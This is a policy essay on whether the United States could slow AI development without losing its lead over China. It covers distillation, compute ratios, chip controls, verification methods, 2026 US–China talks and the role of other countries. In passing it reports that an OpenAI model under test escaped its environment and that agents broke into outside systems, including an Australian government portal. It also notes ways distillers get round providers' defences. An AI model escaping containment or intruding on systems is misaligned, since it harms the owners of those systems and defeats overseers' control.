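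The result depends heavily on the ratio. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. With that ratio of 5.3, the rule predicts a lead of 7.8 months, which is so close to the gap Epoch observes that drafting would account for only about a month. The Federal Reserve compared whole countries, whereas the Institute for Progress compared what the labs can use, which is the better guide to what they can build. Still, the difference shows how uncertain the 13-month figure is.

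The subtraction also leaves no room for cheaper data, borrowed ideas, theft or the ingenuity of Chinese researchers. Thirteen months minus 6.5 is 6.5, about the gap that Epoch observes, so distillation alone would account for all of China's catching up. If any of the other factors matters much, either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or computing power alone should give a lead of more than 13. ChinaTalk takes the second view and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It doubts that Chinese labs make up the difference through greater efficiency, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments, and useful discoveries spread in both directions.

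Several people who follow model training closely think distillation is overrated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the larger improvements come later, when it is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks Chinese labs copy models because it is cheaper than paying human experts, but that they could hire experts in China if they had to. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during this later stage, because it would cost too much and help too little.

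If Beren and Lambert are right, losing access to American models would make Chinese development more expensive but wouldn't slow it by six months. Their criticism applies less to other forms of drafting, because a lab that never copies a model's answers still benefits from knowing which methods worked for OpenAI.

### How much lead a slowdown would cost

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and then runs at half speed for 12 months, making six months of normal progress. The effect on its lead depends on how much of China's pace comes from American advances.

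| Share of China's pace that depends on the US | China's progress in 12 months | US lead after 12 months | When China would draw level if the US stayed at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month | After 14 months |
| Half | 9 months | 4 months | After 28 months |
| All | 6 months | 7 months | Never |

In general, if the US runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months and a share *d* of China's pace depends on US progress, the slowdown delays American AI by (1 − *s*)*T* months and shortens the US lead by (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*T* months. A country with a lead of *L* months can therefore delay its own progress by *L*/(1 − *d*) months before its rival catches up. This limit is the same whether the country stops completely for a short time or slows down slightly for a long time.

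Amodei assumes the least favourable case. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". That is true if *d* is zero, but if *d* is one half, the United States could delay by 14 months before using up a seven-month lead.

The Institute for Progress's estimate partly supports a value of one half, although halving the gap is not the same as supplying half of China's pace. Suppose drafting always puts Chinese labs midway between what they could build alone and the best American model. If China's own abilities grow at full speed while the American frontier moves at half speed, the midpoint moves at three-quarters speed, as in the middle row of the table. China then draws level only when it could have done so alone, because a developer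 gains nothing by copying a model no better than its own. On this assumption, the US could delay by 13 or 14 months before losing its lead, since that is how far China would trail without drafting. If the sceptics about distillation are right and other forms of drafting also matter little, the figure is closer to the seven months that Epoch observes.

The table also assumes that an American slowdown would affect China at once, which is unlikely. If China could only reproduce each American advance seven months after it appeared, it would keep its full pace for the first seven months of the slowdown while it caught up with earlier American work. After 12 months, the American lead would be only 3.5 months of normal progress, which is what the United States achieves in seven months at half speed. China would get closer, but it could never overtake the United States by imitation alone.

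### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

One way to slow development is to restrict its inputs, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, even a large cut causes a fairly short delay. By the rule above, halving its computing power would set the United States back 3.25 months. To lose six months, as in the example of a year at half speed, it would need a severe cut, to about 28% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

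Limits on automated research are harder to assess. If AI systems begin to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), progress could accelerate so much that past trends no longer apply. A country that limited such research could then fall as far behind in weeks as it once would have in months. However, the Hindustan Times article reports that, according to researchers at Chinese labs, recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation will not have.

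The other policy is to let companies develop models at full speed but require them to delay release. This would not strictly be a slowdown, but American regulation is heading that way, according to ChinaTalk. Delaying release would affect China differently, because Chinese labs can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Suppose again that the American lead is seven months, and that American companies release nothing for six months while their internal models improve as usual. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American releases, the gap between public models shrinks to one month, but the gap with the best internal American model stays at seven. If half of China's pace depends on releases, the public gap is four months and the internal gap is ten. If all of it does, the gaps are seven and 13 months. In the first two cases China appears to be catching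 up, but the true American lead is unchanged in the first and three months longer in the second.

This calculation leaves out what Chinese labs can still learn from older models, as well as theft, which becomes more tempting as unreleased models improve. American companies would also lose revenue that pays for research, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. The more serious drawback is that delaying releases does not reduce the danger inside the companies. ChinaTalk suggests combining a release delay with limits on inputs, so that the lead gained from the delay could offset the lead lost to the limits.

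### What could upset these estimates

American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, China will depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown will no longer slow China much.

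If the midpoint assumption is right, though, this would barely change how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Without drafting, the lead would gradually widen towards 13 months, but a slowdown would then reduce it at the full rate instead of half the rate. The possible delay would be shorter if the loss of American data pushed Chinese labs to become more capable on their own. ByteDance is trying to do this. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models, because doing so could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass them. He accepted that the company would fall behind for a time.

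The defences may also fail. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an AI system writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can see the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden.

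China could also shorten the American lead by acquiring more computing power. By the rule above, each halving of the ratio would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures but still faced major bottlenecks. One of them is memory. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. It also reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Meanwhile, new American restrictions on renting chips abroad may delay the next large models from Moonshot and its competitor Zhipu.

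Electricity is a longer-term concern. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and The Brussels Times argues that agreeing to a slowdown would mean accepting a limit just as this advantage becomes clearer. Qian replies that chips are the tighter constraint, since power is of little use to a country without enough chips to run. She also doubts that talent will decide the matter soon. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. These are good reasons to think that a slowdown of a year or so would not let China leap ahead, but they give less confidence about a slowdown lasting a decade.

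An average gap can also hide large differences between fields. American models seem to be further ahead in cyber operations, where a joint US-UK assessment that Heffernan cites found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models. The gap is probably smallest in software engineering, which many of the distillation campaigns have targeted. On one test of coding agents, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7. The size of the coding gap is especially important because AI research consists largely of writing software. A country seven months behind overall but only two months behind in coding might be closer to automating research than the average suggests.

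### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

A slowdown might be worth it even if China did overtake the US, depending on how likely it was to prevent a catastrophe and how bad a Chinese lead would be by comparison. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. Someone who thinks such a lead would be a tenth as bad as human extinction should accept the slowdown if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than two points, while someone who thinks the two would be equally bad should require a cut of more than 20 points.

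Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI. Evidence supports its concern about what an authoritarian state would do with the technology. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese institutions are using distilled models, or proposing to, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. But they are doing this while China is behind, so only the additional harm China could do by being ahead counts against a slowdown. That harm depends on how long the lead would last and whether it could become permanent. A lead of a few months on a benchmark would not by itself give China control of the future.

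The argument from values also assumes that somebody controls the most advanced AI. If a system escapes human control, neither the Chinese nor the American government's values will shape what it does. People who expect this to happen whoever builds the system have little reason to care which country does, except to the extent that one would be more careful than the other.

Chinese companies tend to release models soon after finishing them, and most publish their best models for anyone to download, after which nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic complains that some of these models are near the frontier but lack safeguards against misuse. American progress contributes to this problem. 80,000 Hours observes that the dangers of the best American model can be expected in Chinese models about six months later. If Chinese labs depend on American advances, a US slowdown would also delay dangerous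 open models.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese government would be reckless. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do when a Chinese lab builds a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to attack computer systems alarmed the White House in 2026. Beijing might require licences, restrict the model or let the company release it. Until that happens, there is little direct evidence of how it would act. The American record is mixed, since in the summer of 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. An American lead could also concentrate power in one person or company, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named as one of the two main risks of AI (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

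A Chinese lead could well be worse than an American one, both for political freedom and for safety. But that alone is not enough reason to reject a slowdown, because continuing without one is also dangerous. People who oppose a slowdown on these grounds rarely say how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to avoid a Chinese lead.

### Whether Washington would slow down

The White House has shown little interest in finding out whether a slowdown would hand China the lead. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Yet Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on selling American chips abroad. 80,000 Hours points out that this contradicts his concern about the American lead, since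 China's shortage of chips is one of the main reasons for that lead.

The administration has been more willing to control releases. According to ChinaTalk, after Mythos it set up an approval system for the most advanced models that is mandatory in practice, though not in law. This is compatible with "winning the race", since a developer can still use a model awaiting approval to help build the next one. Limiting training would be a much larger step.

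The rest of the government has mostly tried to slow China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, several bills in Congress would further restrict Chinese access to chips. Sanders's bill to suspend advanced AI development is an exception. Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time to support pacing.

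Many of the safety rules under discussion would hardly affect the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander lists proposals that would make the biggest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help cause mass casualties. He thinks these would burden companies little. If such rules slowed American development by as much as 1%, the US would lose less than four days of its lead in a year, even if China did not slow down at all in response. Fear of losing the lead to China is therefore a poor reason to reject rules like these, although it is a stronger reason to oppose a long halt.

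Politicians could in principle accept a slowdown once the US lead was large enough, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large that would be, nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better, and Amodei wants it to be "as large as possible". Qian thinks the difficulty is partly psychological, because news about Chinese electricity, engineers or popular open models keeps making the lead feel smaller than test results indicate. Without some agreed figure, further gains over China will not bring the government any closer to using its lead for safety.

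## Whether China could be brought to slow down

The usual argument against an American slowdown in AI development is that the United States can't risk slowing down alone because of China. Grace wrote that if the United States is otherwise willing, China could end the race: "China could propose mutual slowing down, and the US would go along."

She thought people missed this because they assumed they could influence only their own country. They also tend to think it realistic to expect a rival to keep believing in the race even if the belief is false. But a false belief that leads to disaster would hurt the rival too, so Chinese leaders have as much reason as anyone to get the question right.

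For the reversal to work, four things must be true:

- Chinese leaders think the danger is serious enough to give something up for.
- They prefer a limit on both countries to their own prospects in a race.
- Washington would accept such a limit.
- Each government would believe that the other was keeping to it.

### Whether Chinese leaders see the danger

Xi Jinping spoke about the risks of AI at both of his most recent meetings with Trump. At the White House in September, he said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should prevent its misuse together, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He repeated the point about human control in Shenzhen in November. But that same week he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth"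 and urged them to use more AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

Xi's two positions are consistent because "human control" is a requirement for the finished system, not for how fast it is built. A government that trusts its engineers to stay in control can endorse the phrase and still build as fast as possible. His speeches are therefore good evidence that he thinks the subject matters, but weak evidence that he would accept a slowdown.

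Chinese policy is similar. The AI Safety Governance Framework has listed loss of human control as a risk since Chinese standards bodies first issued it in 2024, but the current version, 3.0, is guidance, not law. China does have binding rules for AI. Since 2023, companies have had to put chatbots and similar services through a security assessment before offering them to the public. Those rules mainly cover the content these services produce. Beijing can evidently constrain its AI companies, but it has not yet used that power to limit how capable their models become.

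The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed American calls for pacing as "fearmongering", but it may have been objecting to their source rather than denying the danger. The calls came from companies that compete with Chinese ones, and Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, also wants the American lead over China to be as large as possible. A Chinese official could be quite worried about AI and still reject a proposal from someone who hopes to keep China behind. We don't know how the ministry would respond to an offer that didn't favour the United States, since Washington has never made one.

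China's international proposals have so far been about spreading AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology. This fits with Metacast's podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, whose guest argues that China is running several races at once. Chinese companies want to keep pace with American models, but they also want models that are small, cheap and as widely used as possible. If that is right, a limit on only the most advanced models would still let China pursue much of what it wants.

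### What China would gain or lose

Whether China should prefer a mutual limit depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to win the race. Suppose that, for either country, winning is worth ten units, losing is worth minus ten, and a limit that preserves the present order is worth zero. If China has a 20% chance of winning, it expects to lose six units by racing, even if AI is perfectly safe, so it should want the limit. The United States has an 80% chance and expects to gain six units, so it should accept the limit only if it thinks the risk of disaster outweighs that gain. If it would lose 80 units in a disaster, it must put the risk above about 7%.

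American officials might be suspicious if Beijing proposed a freeze, because the country that is behind has a reason to propose one whether or not it believes in the danger. They could see the offer as a way to stop the United States from winning. Their suspicion would grow if the agreement capped AI capability, because Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached the cap while American companies stood still.

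China might lose interest in a limit if its leaders thought they were likely to win. If they put their chance of winning at 60%, they would expect to gain two units from racing, and would prefer a limit only if they thought the risk of disaster was above about 2.4%. China's advantage in electricity and its efforts to make better chips may strengthen its position over time. A government that expects to be stronger in three years has a reason to put off a deal that would lock in the current balance of power.

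China has two more reasons to wait. The United States might restrain its own companies first, which would give China a slower rival without China having to promise anything. Beijing also has more urgent business with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls him "Xi's best option" in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Beijing needs to stop a series of new American export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of his team. Trump has repeatedly refused to "stifle" AI, so proposing limits on it could spoil those negotiations.

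However, these reasons for waiting assume that the race will continue at roughly its present pace. If AI began to speed up its own development, China might soon have little to offer in return for American restraint. The blog Continuations adds an economic reason to act soon, suggesting that a slower pace would give China time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports. This is plausible, but there is no sign that Chinese leaders agree. On balance, a cautious government in Beijing has good reasons both to want a limit and to let Washington ask for it.

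### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. After their May summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). When asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The Next Web read this as a sign that AI was now on the agenda rather than as a policy.

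Chinese accounts presented the same meeting as more significant. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a comment published ten days after the meeting, credited the leaders with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two presidents had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He did not explain what the consensus was.

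The first concrete results came in September. US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during their trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At the White House a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times found that the two governments described these outcomes in similar terms but used different names for the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred "super intelligence", but Chinese statements still refer to AI.

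An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Earlier in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. But Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash would each concern different officials.

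Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary, to CNBC | The leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously |
| Trump, to reporters on 20 November | He and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails" |
| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control; the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general |

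Bessent's remarks come from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Trump's from KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing about military decisions or joint guardrails and presents the passage on AI as Xi's own view. The Chinese government has neither confirmed nor publicly contradicted the American version. At the end of November, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

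Nothing the two leaders agreed in 2026 would make either country build AI more slowly. The incident channel is for use after something goes wrong, and the military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI development did not slow down afterwards.

A less prominent item, an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, comes closest to slowdown work. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to make this exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments used the same tests, they could later agree that any company whose model failed one must stop. But Bessent presented the exchange as a way to manage shared risks while the two countries continued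 to compete, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences.

### Whether Washington would accept a limit

Grace's reversal doesn't fit the United States of 2026 well, because the Trump administration's objection to slowing down is not only about China. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good".

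News outlets disagree about one important word in that speech. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and a longer account from the Indian agency ANI report that Trump rejected "globalist regulation", while IANS, relying on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation". If he said "globalist", he was ruling out worldwide rules but might still accept a deal between two countries, which would fit his announcement the next day of guardrails for "the two of us". The joint guardrails would have to be weak if he said "robust", because he was then ruling out strong rules of any kind.

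Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A mutual limit would prevent the United States from extending its lead, even if it kept the lead it had. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him freer to approve talks. But the same confidence should make him less willing to accept a limit, since a country that expects to win has more to lose by stopping.

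Some of this confidence, and much of the talk about a race, came from the AI industry. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of a longer campaign by technology executives, who benefit from the idea of a race with China. If officials adopted the idea because companies persuaded them to, a slowdown proposal from Beijing might not change their minds immediately.

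A credible Chinese offer to slow down would still change the American debate. Opponents of regulation have argued that it would hold back innovation and help China to lead. The offer would answer the argument about China, leaving them with the one about innovation, which is harder to defend to voters who already think AI is moving too fast. Trump would also not be the only American to hear the offer. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, and a future president could accept what this one refuses. China therefore has reason to make the offer, even though Washington will probably refuse it and little can be expected before 2029.

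### How each side could check the other

Neither government would slow down just because the other promised to. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, since the largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of factories and use a lot of electricity.

Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), divide the available methods into three groups:

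- A state can look from outside, without the other's permission. It can use satellite images, energy consumption, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers.
- It can send inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI developers, if the other state lets them in.
- It can rely on the chips themselves to report where they are or what they are doing.

Observation from outside is already good at finding large data centres, but it can't reveal what the chips inside are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested how inspectors might find out. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the copies from a sample of chips matched those records. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could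 build up a secret stock.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a country had been used in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million. But sampling can find a violation only among the chips inspectors know about. American officials would need a reliable count of the chips Huawei makes and the chips smugglers have brought into China, and nobody has shown that they could get one.

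If each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months, small violations of a limit would gain a country little time. To gain a year, it would need roughly 13 times its permitted amount, which would be hard to hide. This makes a limit on computing power easier to police than a ban on biological weapons, which a small laboratory can make. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit would become looser every year. The 3.25-month estimate would no longer hold if AI began to automate AI research.

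Some of the remaining difficulties are political. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may also be able to steal the model, so both countries would want devices that confirm compliance without revealing anything else. Engineers would need time to build devices that both sides trusted, which is a reason to start before there is an agreement to verify.

Each government would also have to believe that the agreement would last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has two years left in office. A Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that a promise based on that friendship would still hold in 2029. American officials could doubt China's promise too, because no independent court or legislature there could hold the leadership to it.

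### Slowing China by force

The United States already slows Chinese AI without China's agreement by restricting sales of advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also limited remote use of these chips. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that on 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains.

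Chip controls have advantages over persuasion. They work even if Chinese leaders don't believe in the danger. They also preserve an American lead that the United States could use to slow its own AI development, and they would leave fewer chips in China to count under an agreement.

But the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Trump said after the summit that if Americans don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". If that happens, the United States will lose both its ability to slow China by withholding chips and its best source of information about how many chips China has.

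It is harder to establish whether the controls also make Chinese leaders less open to persuasion. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which reads as a complaint about the controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rules, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted a Chinese scholar, He Weiwen, who said that Washington must deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. Yet Xi went ahead with the summit and called for closer coordination on AI safety. The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, but the talks have not touched on limits, so we can't tell from them whether China would agree to a limit while the controls remain.

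Whether China would slow down depends in large part on what the United States does with its own AI. If the United States denies China chips while building as fast as it can, Chinese leaders will conclude that Americans see AI as a prize, and will have little reason to believe warnings that it may kill whoever wins the race. If the United States also limited its own companies, the chip controls would look more like an effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. It could also offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit on AI development, although some officials would oppose giving up an advantage they regard as permanent.

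Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, who wrote the advertisement, proposed a more drastic kind of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and if necessary with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it roughly describes the current situation.

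The scheme doesn't require trust, and China could use it against an American company as readily as the United States could use it against a Chinese one. The threat of sabotage works like the six-unit penalty that turned Grace's mixed game into an assurance game at a 20% risk of disaster. If a builder thinks there is only an even chance of being sabotaged, the loss from sabotage has to be 12 units to have the same effect.

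The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually and largely out of sight. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a model that was never a threat if it acts on suspicion. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few months if the developer has copies of its work elsewhere. And the threat of sabotage encourages each country to hide its data centres and harden them against attack, which makes verification harder.

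Deterrence and agreement both require the two governments to share some idea of which projects are intolerable, because a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know what would trigger it. Talks about which projects those are could therefore serve either purpose. But a threat to bomb data centres is a poor way to start persuading a government, and the deterrence scheme makes most sense as a fallback for states that have failed to agree.

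### Who can reach Chinese decision-makers

Officials have the most direct access. Bessent, who negotiates with China on trade, has become one of the main American voices on AI diplomacy. His dual role gives AI a regular place in high-level talks, but it competes for attention with tariffs, farm exports and rare minerals. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two sides might prefer to start with an easier topic, such as agriculture, and build trust from there.

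People outside government can discuss measures that officials can't yet propose. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Chinese colleagues. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who has led an expert committee that advises the government on AI. Few foreign campaigners could gain standing in Beijing comparable to that of Yao, whom Xi wrote to in 2024 to praise his teaching.

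At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on several "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Nobody has shown that the dialogues led them to sign, and the companies had other reasons to do so. The dialogues do show that senior Chinese scientists share many of their Western colleagues' fears and will say so under their own names.

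The Cold War suggests that scientists can do more than issue statements. In 1986, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Their governments had not managed to agree on such monitoring. In a comparable project for AI, Chinese and American engineers might test a verification device together in a data centre that contains no secrets. This would give both governments some evidence about whether a limit could be checked, without either having to commit itself.

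Less prominent researchers can also be contacted. Grace reported writing to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, of whom perhaps a hundred replied, much as Americans do. The replies show that strangers can start a conversation, but not that they can change anyone's mind. Grace said she didn't know how people in China would respond to arguments about the risk. Chinese researchers who were persuaded would have less freedom than Americans to campaign in public, so they would mostly exert influence by advising companies and officials.

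Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Neither is about to sign a treaty to slow AI. But in their new dialogue, the two countries have not yet settled which tests they will share or what counts as an incident, and scientists who know both systems could help draft the answers.

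## What other countries could do

Only the United States and China take part in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi began in 2026, but other countries also affect how fast AI develops. A third country can supply or withhold something the leading developers need. It can broker an agreement between the two powers. It can also undo a slowdown by taking in companies and researchers who don't want to slow down.

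Most third countries seem more afraid of missing out on advanced AI than of it arriving too soon. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes one reason. Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model, and less than two weeks later, in June, Washington ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. Washington later lifted the order, but a government that has lost access once may use any leverage it has to get more AI rather than to slow it down.

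### Refusing to supply chips and equipment

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, but they can't produce them in quantity without suppliers in at least four other countries.

| Country | What its companies supply | How soon a refusal would slow chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML builds the only machines that print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light | Slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have, unless ASML also stopped maintaining them |
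| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips and joins them to their memory | Within months, although TSMC also has a factory in Arizona |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Within months, once stocks ran out |
| Japan | Several companies make the light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and coating machines that chip factories use | Within months for the chemicals and wafers, more slowly for the machines |

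The MIT Center for International Studies argues that the United States can't slow China's technological progress much without help from the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. American developers depend on the same allies.

A refusal would not affect the chips already in data centres. If American developers would normally triple their computing power in a year, and a refusal stopped all new deliveries, after a year they would have a third of what they expected, or about 1.6 doublings less. By the earlier rule that each doubling is worth 3.25 months, this would delay them by about five months. A two-year refusal would delay them by about ten. If South Korea alone refused, and the American company Micron could supply a fifth of the memory the developers needed, the first year's delay would be about three and a half months.

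Suppliers would lose a lot by doing this. North American customers provide roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and chips are South Korea's largest export. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence. The US government could retaliate against ASML in particular, because the company makes the light sources for its machines in California.

*Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested how far countries can use their place in the supply chain to influence the leading powers. In the example it discusses, the United States pressed the Netherlands in negotiations between 2022 and 2024 over ASML's sales to China, and the Dutch government eventually restricted older machines as well as the newest ones. Third countries have therefore shown that they can help one power slow the other, but not that they can slow both.

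These restrictions also make it difficult for suppliers to treat both countries equally. China already does without ASML's best machines, so a new refusal to sell them would mainly hurt American developers and shrink their lead. Washington would probably see that as help for China. To slow both countries, suppliers would also have to stop selling China the older equipment, spare parts and chemicals that its chip factories still import.

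Winter-Levy recommends that countries seek leverage in the supply chain, mainly to keep their access to the best models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises them to seek enough bargaining power to avoid subordination, without cutting themselves off from valuable partners. Countries that use their position in the supply chain to obtain better models can't easily also use it to demand that everyone stop building them.

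### Making market access conditional

Countries that supply nothing essential may still be valuable customers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order its developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

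The Brussels Times calls the EU's AI Act the most complete regulatory toolkit for pacing, but dismisses it as "rules without leverage" because Europe doesn't make the leading models. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies sell or release in Europe. A company could train a far more powerful model in Texas and use it only to speed up its own research, and the Commission could not withdraw that model because it was never on the European market. The Act would slow development only if companies changed how they build models to keep selling in Europe.

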